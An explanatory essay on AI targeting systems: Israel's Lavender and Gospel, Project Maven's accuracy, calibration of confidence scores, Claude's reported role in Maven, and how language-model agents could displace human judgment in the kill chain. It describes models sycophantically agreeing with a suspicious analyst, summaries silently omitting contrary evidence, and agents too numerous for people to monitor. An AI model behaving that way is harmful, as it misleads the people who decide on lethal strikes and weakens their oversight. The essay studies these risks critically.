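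Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but the mechanism's error rate should be compared with that of the older method, in which officers cross-checked each person's role, home and movements. Even a low average error rate would not justify treating every name alike when some had barely passed the threshold.

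### The Gospel

A second Israeli system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings. +972 Magazine spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community for its account. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or nearly 430 a day. A former officer said a person looks over each target but need not spend long on it. Another source said staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same learning method as Lavender, though less is known about the Gospel.

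Each target file for a private home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Commanders set a limit, and under "Collateral Damage 5" staff could act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer. This is another threshold that depends on a number that can be badly wrong. If a file lists five civilian residents and two displaced families of five have since moved in, the house holds 15 civilians, but the file still falls within the limit. By November 2023 the UN counted 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza, so crowded houses must have been common. +972 Magazine reported that automated software miscounted the non-combatants in homes.

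### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF told +972 Magazine that its AI tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the IDF telling the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The IDF also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is a terrorist (The Washington Times, 2024). The Jerusalem Post quotes it as saying that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

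The denial that any prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes this software is either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. So there is fairly strong evidence that Israel had a system for scoring people.

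The evidence about how officers used the scores is weaker, because it rests on anonymous testimony and the witnesses differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war and widened the bombing some weeks later. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

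The two accounts may also overlap more than they seem to, because an analyst could follow a rule to verify every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. The dispute is over whether the analyst looked at any evidence other than the rating and the sound of a voice. If the software logs which files analysts open, the IDF could use those logs to settle this.

### What calibration means

A rating of 80 on a scale of 1 to 100 means an 80% chance that a person is a militant only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the people rated 80 turn out to be militants. Developers test calibration by grouping outputs by score and checking what share of each group is correct.

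A confidence score can be well calibrated without helping an operator choose between targets. If one in ten trucks in a valley is a launcher, a program that gives every truck a 10% score is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which trucks are more likely to be launchers.

A score can also be accurate on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose four-fifths of the detections with a score of 80% come from clear days, when 90% are right, and one-fifth come from snowy days, when 40% are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the score passes the test even though it is too low for clear days and twice as high as it should be for snowy ones.

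### Why scores fail in new conditions

Snow covers the outlines that a vision model relies on, and a different sensor angle changes them. A launcher looks like a long rectangle from above, but its tubes are visible from the side. A cautious person who had never seen one from the side might say they were unsure what it was. Many models' confidence scores can't show this uncertainty because of how they are calculated.

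Such a model first gives each label a raw number, then converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to one. If the raw numbers are 6 for a launcher and 2 for a tanker, the usual formula is:

- confidence in "launcher" = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²) = 98%

For a snow-covered truck, both raw numbers might fall by 7, to −1 and −5. The confidence is still 98%, because it depends only on the difference between them. The truck may now look little like either vehicle, but the model must still divide its confidence between the two. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar images, and the operator then needs to see that result too.

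Scores can also be wrong when the images look familiar but the mix of objects has changed. If half the trucks in the training data were launchers, a calibrated score of 80% means the image multiplies the odds that a truck is a launcher by four. In the valley described earlier, where only one truck in ten is a launcher, the same image gives a probability of 31%, as a single report did.

War can change what a piece of evidence indicates. One of Sariel's examples is people who often change address. If 30% of fighters and 3% of other people did so before the war, a recent move would multiply the odds that someone was a fighter by ten. In a population where 2% are fighters, that would raise the probability from 2% to 17%. If bombing then drove 80% of both groups from their homes, a move would no longer help tell them apart. Software that still used the pre-war figures would give anyone who had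 fled a 17% probability of being a fighter, when the correct figure was 2%. It is not known whether Lavender did this, but many civilians change phones and addresses in a war, and both changes are among Sariel's examples.

Developers can recalibrate a model with labelled examples from the new conditions. At the start of a war they have few such examples, and they can't easily find out whether a target was correctly identified if nobody visits it afterwards.

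### Reported accuracy in American systems

An experimental US Air Force targeting program is an extreme example of poor calibration. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90%, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). An operator who believed the score would have expected one error in ten outputs and got seven or eight. Simpson said the program was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. These are one official's round figures for an experiment, so they show that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

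The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites similar or lower figures from the journalist Katrina Manson for the first Maven models, whose detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

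All of these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so the figures are not a good estimate of the accuracy of the software that US forces used against Iran in 2026. The drop in accuracy in bad weather is more likely to still apply, because any model does worse in conditions that its training data lacked.

"60% correct" is also ambiguous. Suppose a valley contains 100 launchers and the software finds 60 of them. If it also labels 20 other vehicles as launchers, 75% of its launcher boxes are right, but if it mislabels 600, only 9% are. An operator looking at a box needs to know how often such boxes are right, and can't work that out from the share of launchers found.

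More recently, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate is a practitioner's judgement, not a test result, and it does not include a rate of false alarms. But it suggests that enemy camouflage can also make an old accuracy figure wrong.

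### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Tests on images don't establish whether a system leads to more or fewer civilian deaths. Shabibi tried to approach that question in a study of US strikes in Somalia that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Maven's software reached a US special forces base there in December 2017, according to Manson. The study compares the harm that Airwars documented in the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

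| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. Maven could still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since its goals included finding more targets faster.

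The increase from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is only weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. The rates represent roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 or more of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, a difference of that size would appear about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

Other changes make it hard to attribute the rise in strikes to Maven. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era rules on strikes. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Strikes surged from April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived.

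The study's "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. A stronger design would separate the periods under the old rules, the new rules without Maven, and the new rules with it, although the middle period would be short. A comparison with a country where Maven arrived but the rules stayed the same would help more.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars took over monitoring Somalia from another organisation in spring 2019 and added hundreds of local sources. It reviewed older events to the same standard, which reduces the risk that later harm looks greater only because recording improved. Some risk remains because videos and social media posts are easier to find for recent strikes.

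The study also seems to include weaker allegations than Airwars does elsewhere. It counts at least 104 deaths in four years across its two periods, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The 91 includes only deaths from declared or likely US actions for which the reporting was fair or the US military confirmed the harm. The military has confirmed five deaths.

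Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that the early system reduced harm. The Somali figures neither support nor refute Palantir's claim, because nobody knows how many civilians 153 strikes under the looser rules would have killed without Maven.

Comparing the error rates of strikes with and without AI would require a record of which strikes used it. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and a senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case in 2026, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. If that is also true inside the military, its investigators cannot make the comparison and commanders cannot learn from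 it.

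## Language models that summarise and interpret intelligence

Somebody can look up a detection threshold of 0.6, object to it if it seems a bad choice, and change it. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and writes replies to requests, has no such setting for what belongs in a summary. If an analyst gives it forty reports about a valley and asks for half a page, it selects what to include each time. Different wording, a different order of reports or a newer version of the model can change the selection.

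### What a summary can leave out

Suppose the file on the truck beside the road contains an intercept that suggests a missile launcher, an informant's week-old report of launchers in the valley, a database entry for a garrison 12 kilometres away, and a drone crew's note that the truck looks like a fuel tanker. A model might write either of these summaries:

- "Signals and human sources both point to missile launchers in the valley, near a known garrison."
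- "One intercept suggests that the truck is a launcher, but a drone crew thinks it is a fuel tanker."

The first is accurate, yet an operator who read only that one would have no reason to ask for another look at the truck.

Older software also discards evidence. For example, a classifier may report that a truck is a launcher and leave out the score it gave to "tanker". But it applies the same rule to every truck, so a tester who finds the problem once knows where else to expect it. A language model may leave out different things from one summary to the next, so even after a hundred good summaries, testers can be less sure that the next one will be good.

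If the platform saves the request, the reports and the reply, an investigator can later work out what the reply omitted. Finding out why is harder, because no written rule produced the omission. The investigator can ask the model, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it produced the original reply.

Links to sources solve only part of this. If each sentence links to a report, the operator can check the sentence against it. But no link leads to the drone crew's note, because no sentence mentions it. To find the note, the operator would need a list of the reports that the model received but did not use.

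The wording of a request can also bias a model's answer. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on an interview with Katrina Manson, lists sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, among the weaknesses that the US military knows about and cannot yet fix. An analyst who asks "What shows that this truck is a launcher?" may get a list of only the supporting evidence. In Kabul, the strike cell read innocent actions as signs of a bomb because it already suspected the car. A model that agrees with a suspicious analyst could repeat that error in its summary.

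### Claude in the Maven Smart System

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Claude then supplied the language functions in Maven. CSIS describes one tool that works on documents users upload, and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. This last use goes well beyond summarising, because no sensor measures intent.

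According to an October 2026 BBC report on MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage. The data then went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, said officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. It is unclear how much those officials checked or rewrote. Scientific American points out that Claude summarises information for the department but can't pull a trigger. However, a one-page brief can still affect whether a person does.

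With language models, Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media, which attributes the figure to Manson. CSIS reports a fivefold increase in targeting speed, which it traces to one unnamed official in Manson's book. The two figures probably have the same origin, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

They also describe what the system could process, not what US forces attacked. US forces attacked about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, and even that number may not be due to AI, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Claude also cannot be the reason that 20 people did the work of 2,000 in the exercises that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites again, because those exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, before Palantir announced Claude's arrival.

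If the 5,000 figure is right, though, it leaves much less time to check each target. Twenty people on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes of staff time per target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than 6 minutes at 5,000. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little sign of why the machine had flagged each target. This is a single case, and it doesn't show that language models caused his behaviour.

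### A change of model during a war

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the department six months to phase Claude out. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that the department would need more than a month even to start moving off the products in use against Iran. The Marine Corps said the same month that it would use Maven without Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

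Accounts of the next few months conflict. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael and these sources could both be right if the late use was outside Maven, but it is unclear whether it was.

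The Pentagon can exclude Claude for now. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a federal appeals court in September upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although a California judge had sided with the company in August over wider federal restrictions.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok, made by xAI, much faster than either. Neither remark is about accuracy. According to Scientific American, every model fails in its own ways. If an operator has learned over several months that one model tends to omit dates, that knowledge becomes useless or misleading after a switch, though the map on the screen may look the same. Naming the model and its version beside each summary would take little space.

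### From answering questions to acting as agents

An agent is a language model connected to other software, such as databases, search tools or the controls of a sensor. It plans a step, carries it out, examines the result and continues until it meets its goal. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project to develop agents. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes their scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

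The Pentagon announced the launch of this project, called Agent Network, on 25 June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Palantir is one of the contractors. The first uses include predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

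The announcement adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That could be true even if agents choose which three of a hundred possibilities a commander sees. The published descriptions don't explain how the agents will narrow down their findings, or whether commanders will be able to see what the agents rejected.

Supervising many agents is a problem in itself. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible, and cites a defence intelligence security official outside the programme who described keeping track of every agent's performance as a major challenge. Stanley (2026) says in *Written Statement for the Record* that the department already had more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform. Most of what he describes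 has little to do with targeting, but he mentions agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

### Why agents might displace human judgment

Davidovic (2026), who works on the ethics of military AI at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that militaries cannot justify using language-model agents to fuse data for lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Her running example is Lattice, an Anduril platform that merges data from thousands of sensors. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre, and asks what would change if it did.

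Her answer rests on four features that make agents useful. Each transfers something from a person to the software:

| Feature | Example | What moves to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, so the agent accepts a lower confidence or sends another sensor | The choice of when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | A drone shows four vehicles, but a patrol and an intercept suggest other numbers, and the agent treats the mismatch as significant | The choice of what conflicting reports mean |
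| Setting sub-goals | The agent turns an order to control the air over a sector into tasks, then reorders them | The translation of a commander's intent |
| Memory | The agent raises the threat level of a quiet area because a similar pattern came before an ambush | The background against which it reads new data |

Designers can write a rule requiring the agent to consult a person, but she points out that a language model may still have to interpret the rule. An agent with memory may also treat two situations differently when they look the same to the operator, who can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

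In one of her examples, interpretation is beneficial. A radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera tracker shows one at 38. An agent could account for the sensors' different delays and viewing angles and conclude that they are probably observing the same vehicle. Older software would need a rule written for that pair of sensors.

Such a rule might work as follows. Suppose the radar's typical error is 2 mph and the camera's is 5:

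- typical error in the difference = √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 mph
- observed difference = 7 mph, or 1.3 times the typical error

Readings of a single vehicle would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so a program that merges readings that differ by less than twice the typical error would merge these. If the camera's typical error were also 2 mph, the difference would be about 2.5 times the typical error, and the program would keep two vehicles on the map. An engineer can read this rule and argue about whether the camera's error is really 5 mph.

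The agent might do better than the rule, because it can use a note that the camera had a poor angle. It might also merge two vehicles just because they are close together. Either way, the operator sees one vehicle, and if the slower of two merged vehicles was a bus, the map no longer shows it.

From the four features, Davidovic reaches her conclusion in these steps:

1. International proposals on military AI call for human judgment. At a minimum, that judgment has to form part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
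2. The main reasons why a force hits one target and not another are the purpose of the operation and the data that identified the target.
3. When agents fuse that data, they take over the initiative and the interpretation.
4. The judgment of the people involved at that stage therefore no longer explains enough of the outcome to meet the minimum.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but she thinks human intent can become too remote from an outcome to explain it. An agent that rewrites its sub-goals and draws on its own memory may act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain.

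She also considers the suggestion that people could monitor the agents as they work. She takes this more seriously, since real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgment. She replies that nobody could follow so many decisions in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI system that also interprets what it sees. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise that monitor.

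Defenders of decision support would probably rely most on the fact that a person still approves the target. She answers with an example in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission better explains the error.

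The comparison is persuasive about final approval. But the officer is human, and in Kabul and Minab people also withheld or failed to pass on the facts that mattered. Commanders relied on other people to select information long before language models existed. When a language model selects it, however, there may be nobody who remembers making the selection and can answer for it.

The comparison also suggests a remedy, requiring the officer to hand over any evidence that points the other way. A prosecutor who has the alibi video has a real decision to make, and so does an operator who has the drone crew's note about a tanker. This weakens the third and fourth steps of the argument, because an agent could do much of the fusion and still leave a person to resolve the decisive conflict in the evidence. But the remedy still depends on a person or software recognising the note as contrary evidence,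 which also requires interpretation.

It is also unclear how closely current systems fit her description. An Agent Network that scans continuously and produces options would show initiative and interpretation, but the public descriptions don't establish whether it sets its own sub-goals or remembers past operations.

### Contradictions that a model could catch

Without a language model, often nobody would read the material. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Written reports also pile up, and a model can compare a new one with thousands of old ones.

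A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how useful this could be. Suppose 50 of 5,000 target files contain a serious contradiction, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other files. It would flag 288 files, 40 of which have a real contradiction. If staff instead picked 288 files at random to read closely, they would find about three of the 50.

That is a strong case for using models as checkers, which is the purpose of the functions Palantir reportedly added to Maven after Minab. But the ten files the model misses become more dangerous if staff treat every unflagged file as sound. A model can also compare only data it can access. At Minab, the analyst's remark about the building was in a tool with no link to the targeting database, so a model that searched only the database would have missed it as well.

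When used as a checker, the model gives people a reason to open the file. The same model could do harm if it wrote the brief instead, because a fluent one-page summary would give them a reason to leave the file unopened.

### How often the summaries are wrong

Neither side of this argument has good numbers from military use. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone, but gave no accuracy figures. The announcement of Agent Network promises rigorous testing but gives no error rate.

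Washington Technology cites a sceptic, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. Language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text they work with. Sikka argues that some tasks need more computation than this, and that a model cannot avoid producing false statements on those tasks. His argument is a theoretical one about hard tasks and includes no estimate of how often a model will misreport six short intelligence reports. Agents can also hand some calculations to ordinary programs.

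Small error rates add up over a long brief. If 98% of a model's sentences are faithful to its sources and errors are independent, a 20-sentence brief has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of containing no error. At 340 briefs a day, about 110 would contain at least one. Most of those errors might be trivial, but a commander who reads only the brief can't tell which ones are.

Scores from tests on news articles or office documents would only partly predict how well a model summarises intelligence. Those texts are usually complete and written to inform the reader, whereas an intercept may be a fragment of a translated conversation between people who suspect someone is listening. The summary that left out the tanker would also get full marks on a test that counts unsupported sentences or checks citations, because every sentence in it has a source.

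A more useful test would be to plant one decisive fact in a realistic file, such as a date, a contradiction or a sign of civilians, and count how often the summary includes it. Testers would need to repeat the test with reworded requests, and again whenever the model changes. The results would still show little about how the model handles false reports planted by an enemy, unless the testers planted some too.

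### A ban or better safeguards

Davidovic considers two responses. One is to ban language-model agents from data fusion and intelligence analysis. She thinks this is unrealistic because armed forces and industry are already adopting them, though she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

The other is to stop relying on human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot work, since she calls it "window dressing" there that distracts from better measures. She wants new testing methods, including tests of people and software working together, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. She also wants agents to have some controls that no language model interprets.

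That last proposal is the most practical for an operator. Ordinary code could attach a date to every source, keep both speed readings whenever an agent merges two vehicles, and list the reports that a summary did not use. It could not reliably identify which unused report matters, so someone would still have to read the list.

Her choice between a general ban and better safeguards also leaves out a narrower rule. A government could let agents search for contradictions and request more data, but forbid them to merge or discard evidence on their own. This would slow fusion somewhat but keep most of the benefit of having a machine read everything.

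## Telling operators about data quality: labels and what experiments show

Contrary evidence stored in a system helps an operator only if the screen shows it with some indication of its quality. Armed forces already label the quality of much of their data, and researchers have tested how people use such information. In some experiments, people who had more of this information made worse decisions.

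### Grades for sources and reports

The Admiralty Code has been widely used in defence and security since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). It rates the source with a letter and the report with a number. In the US Army's wording, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, an A source has a history of complete reliability, a C source has provided valid information in the past but raises doubts, and an E source has a history of invalid information. A 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the information, and higher numbers are worse ratings.

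F means that nobody knows enough to judge the source, as with a new informant, so it isn't a grade below E. In the common six-step version of the other scale, 6 likewise means that there isn't enough information to judge. Software that sorted reports by letter would rank an untried informant below one known to be unreliable.

A grade of 1 also depends on somebody having checked that the reports are independent. An officer who doesn't know that several reports share an origin can give them a 1 without any real confirmation, and everyone who reads the label then mistakes one source for several.

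Officers are supposed to judge the source and the report separately, but their two ratings tend to go together, so the rating of the report adds less than it seems to. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, 2019) argues that such rating schemes hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. It recommends numerical probabilities, and fresh evaluations as new information comes in. Numbers would at least expose disagreements. If one reader takes "probably true" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, their odds differ by a factor of six without either noticing.

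Kelly and colleagues gave graded information to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts and asked them to rate its accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness. These are separate questions for an operator too, because a report such as "A long vehicle is parked in the valley" might deserve the best possible grade and still be weak evidence of a missile launcher.

The code doesn't record a report's age either. In 2013 the school building at Minab was still inside the naval compound, so a report that year describing it as part of the base could have received a high grade, and would have kept that grade after the fence separated the building from the base.

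### Labels for positions and video

On Link 16, the data link that kept dropping out aboard USS Gettysburg, each track has a track quality number from 0 to 15. It reflects how accurately the reporting unit knows the object's position, which depends partly on how recently the unit updated the track. When several units track the same object, only the one with the best track quality reports it. This saves capacity on the link, but an operator who receives that one track can't tell whether another ship has identified the object differently.

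Track quality also concerns position, not identity. USS Vincennes had an excellent track of an airliner that its crew believed was a fighter.

US forces sort target coordinates by target location error, the distance within which the true position should lie 90% of the time:

| Category | Error |
|---|---|
| I | up to 6 metres |
| II | 7–15 metres |
| III | 16–30 metres |
| IV | 31–91 metres |
| V | 92–305 metres |
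| VI | more than 305 metres |

This label is clear and helps staff choose a weapon, but a coordinate can be category I whether it marks a barracks or a school.

The standards that the United States and its allies use for military drone video let the stream include the time of each frame, the sensor's position and angle, and the estimated error of the location on the ground. A companion standard for software that detects moving objects has fields for the confidence of each detection and the name and version of the algorithm that made it. Many of these fields are optional, so a developer can leave them blank, and a viewing program doesn't have to display them. Still, a standard format already exists for telling the operator which algorithm detected an object.

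### One building on two screens

All of these labels describe a single item of data. An operator judging a target also needs to know how the items fit together. Suppose a system nominates a building in a town, and the operator's screen shows:

- Building 31, militia weapons store
- coordinates, error category I
- score: 88%

A second version of the screen adds five lines:

- origin: one informant, graded C3; two later reports repeat him
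- age: he saw weapons there 14 months ago; latest photograph yesterday
- independent sources: one for the building's use, two for its position
- against: on Tuesday a drone crew saw families queuing outside with empty containers
- test limits: developers have not tested the image software on buildings in towns

This invented example uses the same odds as the truck example, so the score is 88% if the software treats the three reports as independent and 31% if it counts the informant once. If a queue like that is four times as likely at a building with some other use, the probability falls from 31% to 10%.

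An operator wouldn't do this calculation and wouldn't need to, because the line about the queue is enough reason to ask for another look. The line about age shows that yesterday's photograph confirms only that the building is standing. Nothing on the first screen would prompt an operator to question the label, and the precise coordinates may even make it look better founded than it is.

Gardony et al. cite research in which people understood frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", better than percentages, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. An empty field needs careful wording because "Against: none" could mean either that somebody searched and found nothing or that nobody searched, and those call for different decisions.

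The additional lines are about 60 words long and take 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Reading them for 340 targets a day would take 85 minutes. An operator with 72 seconds per decision would spend about a fifth of that time on them. That seems a small amount of time if operators use what they read, which experiments can test.

### Knowing how often an aid is right

Some of the most relevant experiments involve combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies. The aids used in these experiments work like IFF on aircraft. A device on a soldier's rifle queries transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets and shows "unknown" if no reply comes. Friends can also be "unknown", as in the cases of the Tornado's crew and the two aviators off Gettysburg.

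The less often friendly transponders fail, the more likely it is that a figure labeled "unknown" is an enemy. Suppose 50 of 100 figures are enemies, and all 50 show as unknown. If a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, 12 or 13 friends also show as unknown, so 80% of the unknowns are enemies. If half fail, 67% of the unknowns are enemies, but the soldier still sees the same label.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands compared participants who knew the reliability of the "unknown" response with participants who had to work it out from experience. Those who knew it were better at adjusting how much they relied on the response to how much weight it deserved.

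In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson moved the reliability information from a briefing onto the display. They showed it as either a pie chart or a mesh of random dots, and either together with the target's identity or apart from it. In simulated combat, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identity appeared together, and they told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which briefly showed still scenes, the mesh had an advantage only at lower levels of reliability.

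These experiments support telling operators how reliable an aid is, and they suggest putting the figure next to the label it qualifies. A test report on another server, or even in another window, would probably help less. But each aid in the experiments gave only one kind of answer, with a reliability that the researchers had set. A model that looks for many kinds of object in many kinds of weather has no single reliability figure to display.

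*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* also tested an imperfect aid, this time with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification system that was right either always or 60% of the time, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. Both the goggles and the system's reliability significantly affected the results. The study shows that poor reliability matters outside a simulator, but it doesn't show that a label would have helped, because it didn't vary what the soldiers knew about the system.

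### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Explaining an aid's weaknesses can also help operators. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err. Students who were given an explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

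This result complicates the case for giving operators a list of a model's known faults, because explaining a weakness reassured people. Perhaps a mistake seems less alarming when its cause is known. But the explanation doesn't make the aid more accurate. A person who would be right 85% of the time alone will do worse if they start following an aid that is right 70% of the time.

One possible remedy is to make the explanation specific to each picture. If operators are told "The software does badly in snow", they have to remember that rule and check each picture against it. They have less to remember if the warning is "This picture contains snow, and in snow the software is right four times in ten". This kind of warning might still work despite Dzindolet and colleagues' result, but the result is a good reason to test one before relying on it.

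### Adding reasons and uncertainty

The most encouraging numbers come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent proposed a preferred plan, A, and an alternative, B. Plan A was the wrong choice in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message.

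Each participant used three versions of the screen. One showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The fullest version also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates at which participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. The lower two rows of the table follow from those rates and the mix of five right and three wrong recommendations.

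| | Plan only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Accepted recommendations that were wrong | 26% | 19% | 11% |

Showing participants the agent's reasons helped them accept good plans, and also showing uncertainty added almost nothing. Seeing the uncertainty did help them reject bad plans, which is the ability an operator checking targets most needs. Participants who saw only the plan caught little more than half of the agent's mistakes, even though it made many.

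The three versions did not differ in response time or workload. Trust and ratings of the screen's usability rose along with performance.

The experiment's result is hard to apply to targeting because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, as Bhaskara notes, even when the agent's recommendation was wrong. In a real system, the statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, as when a score is poorly calibrated.

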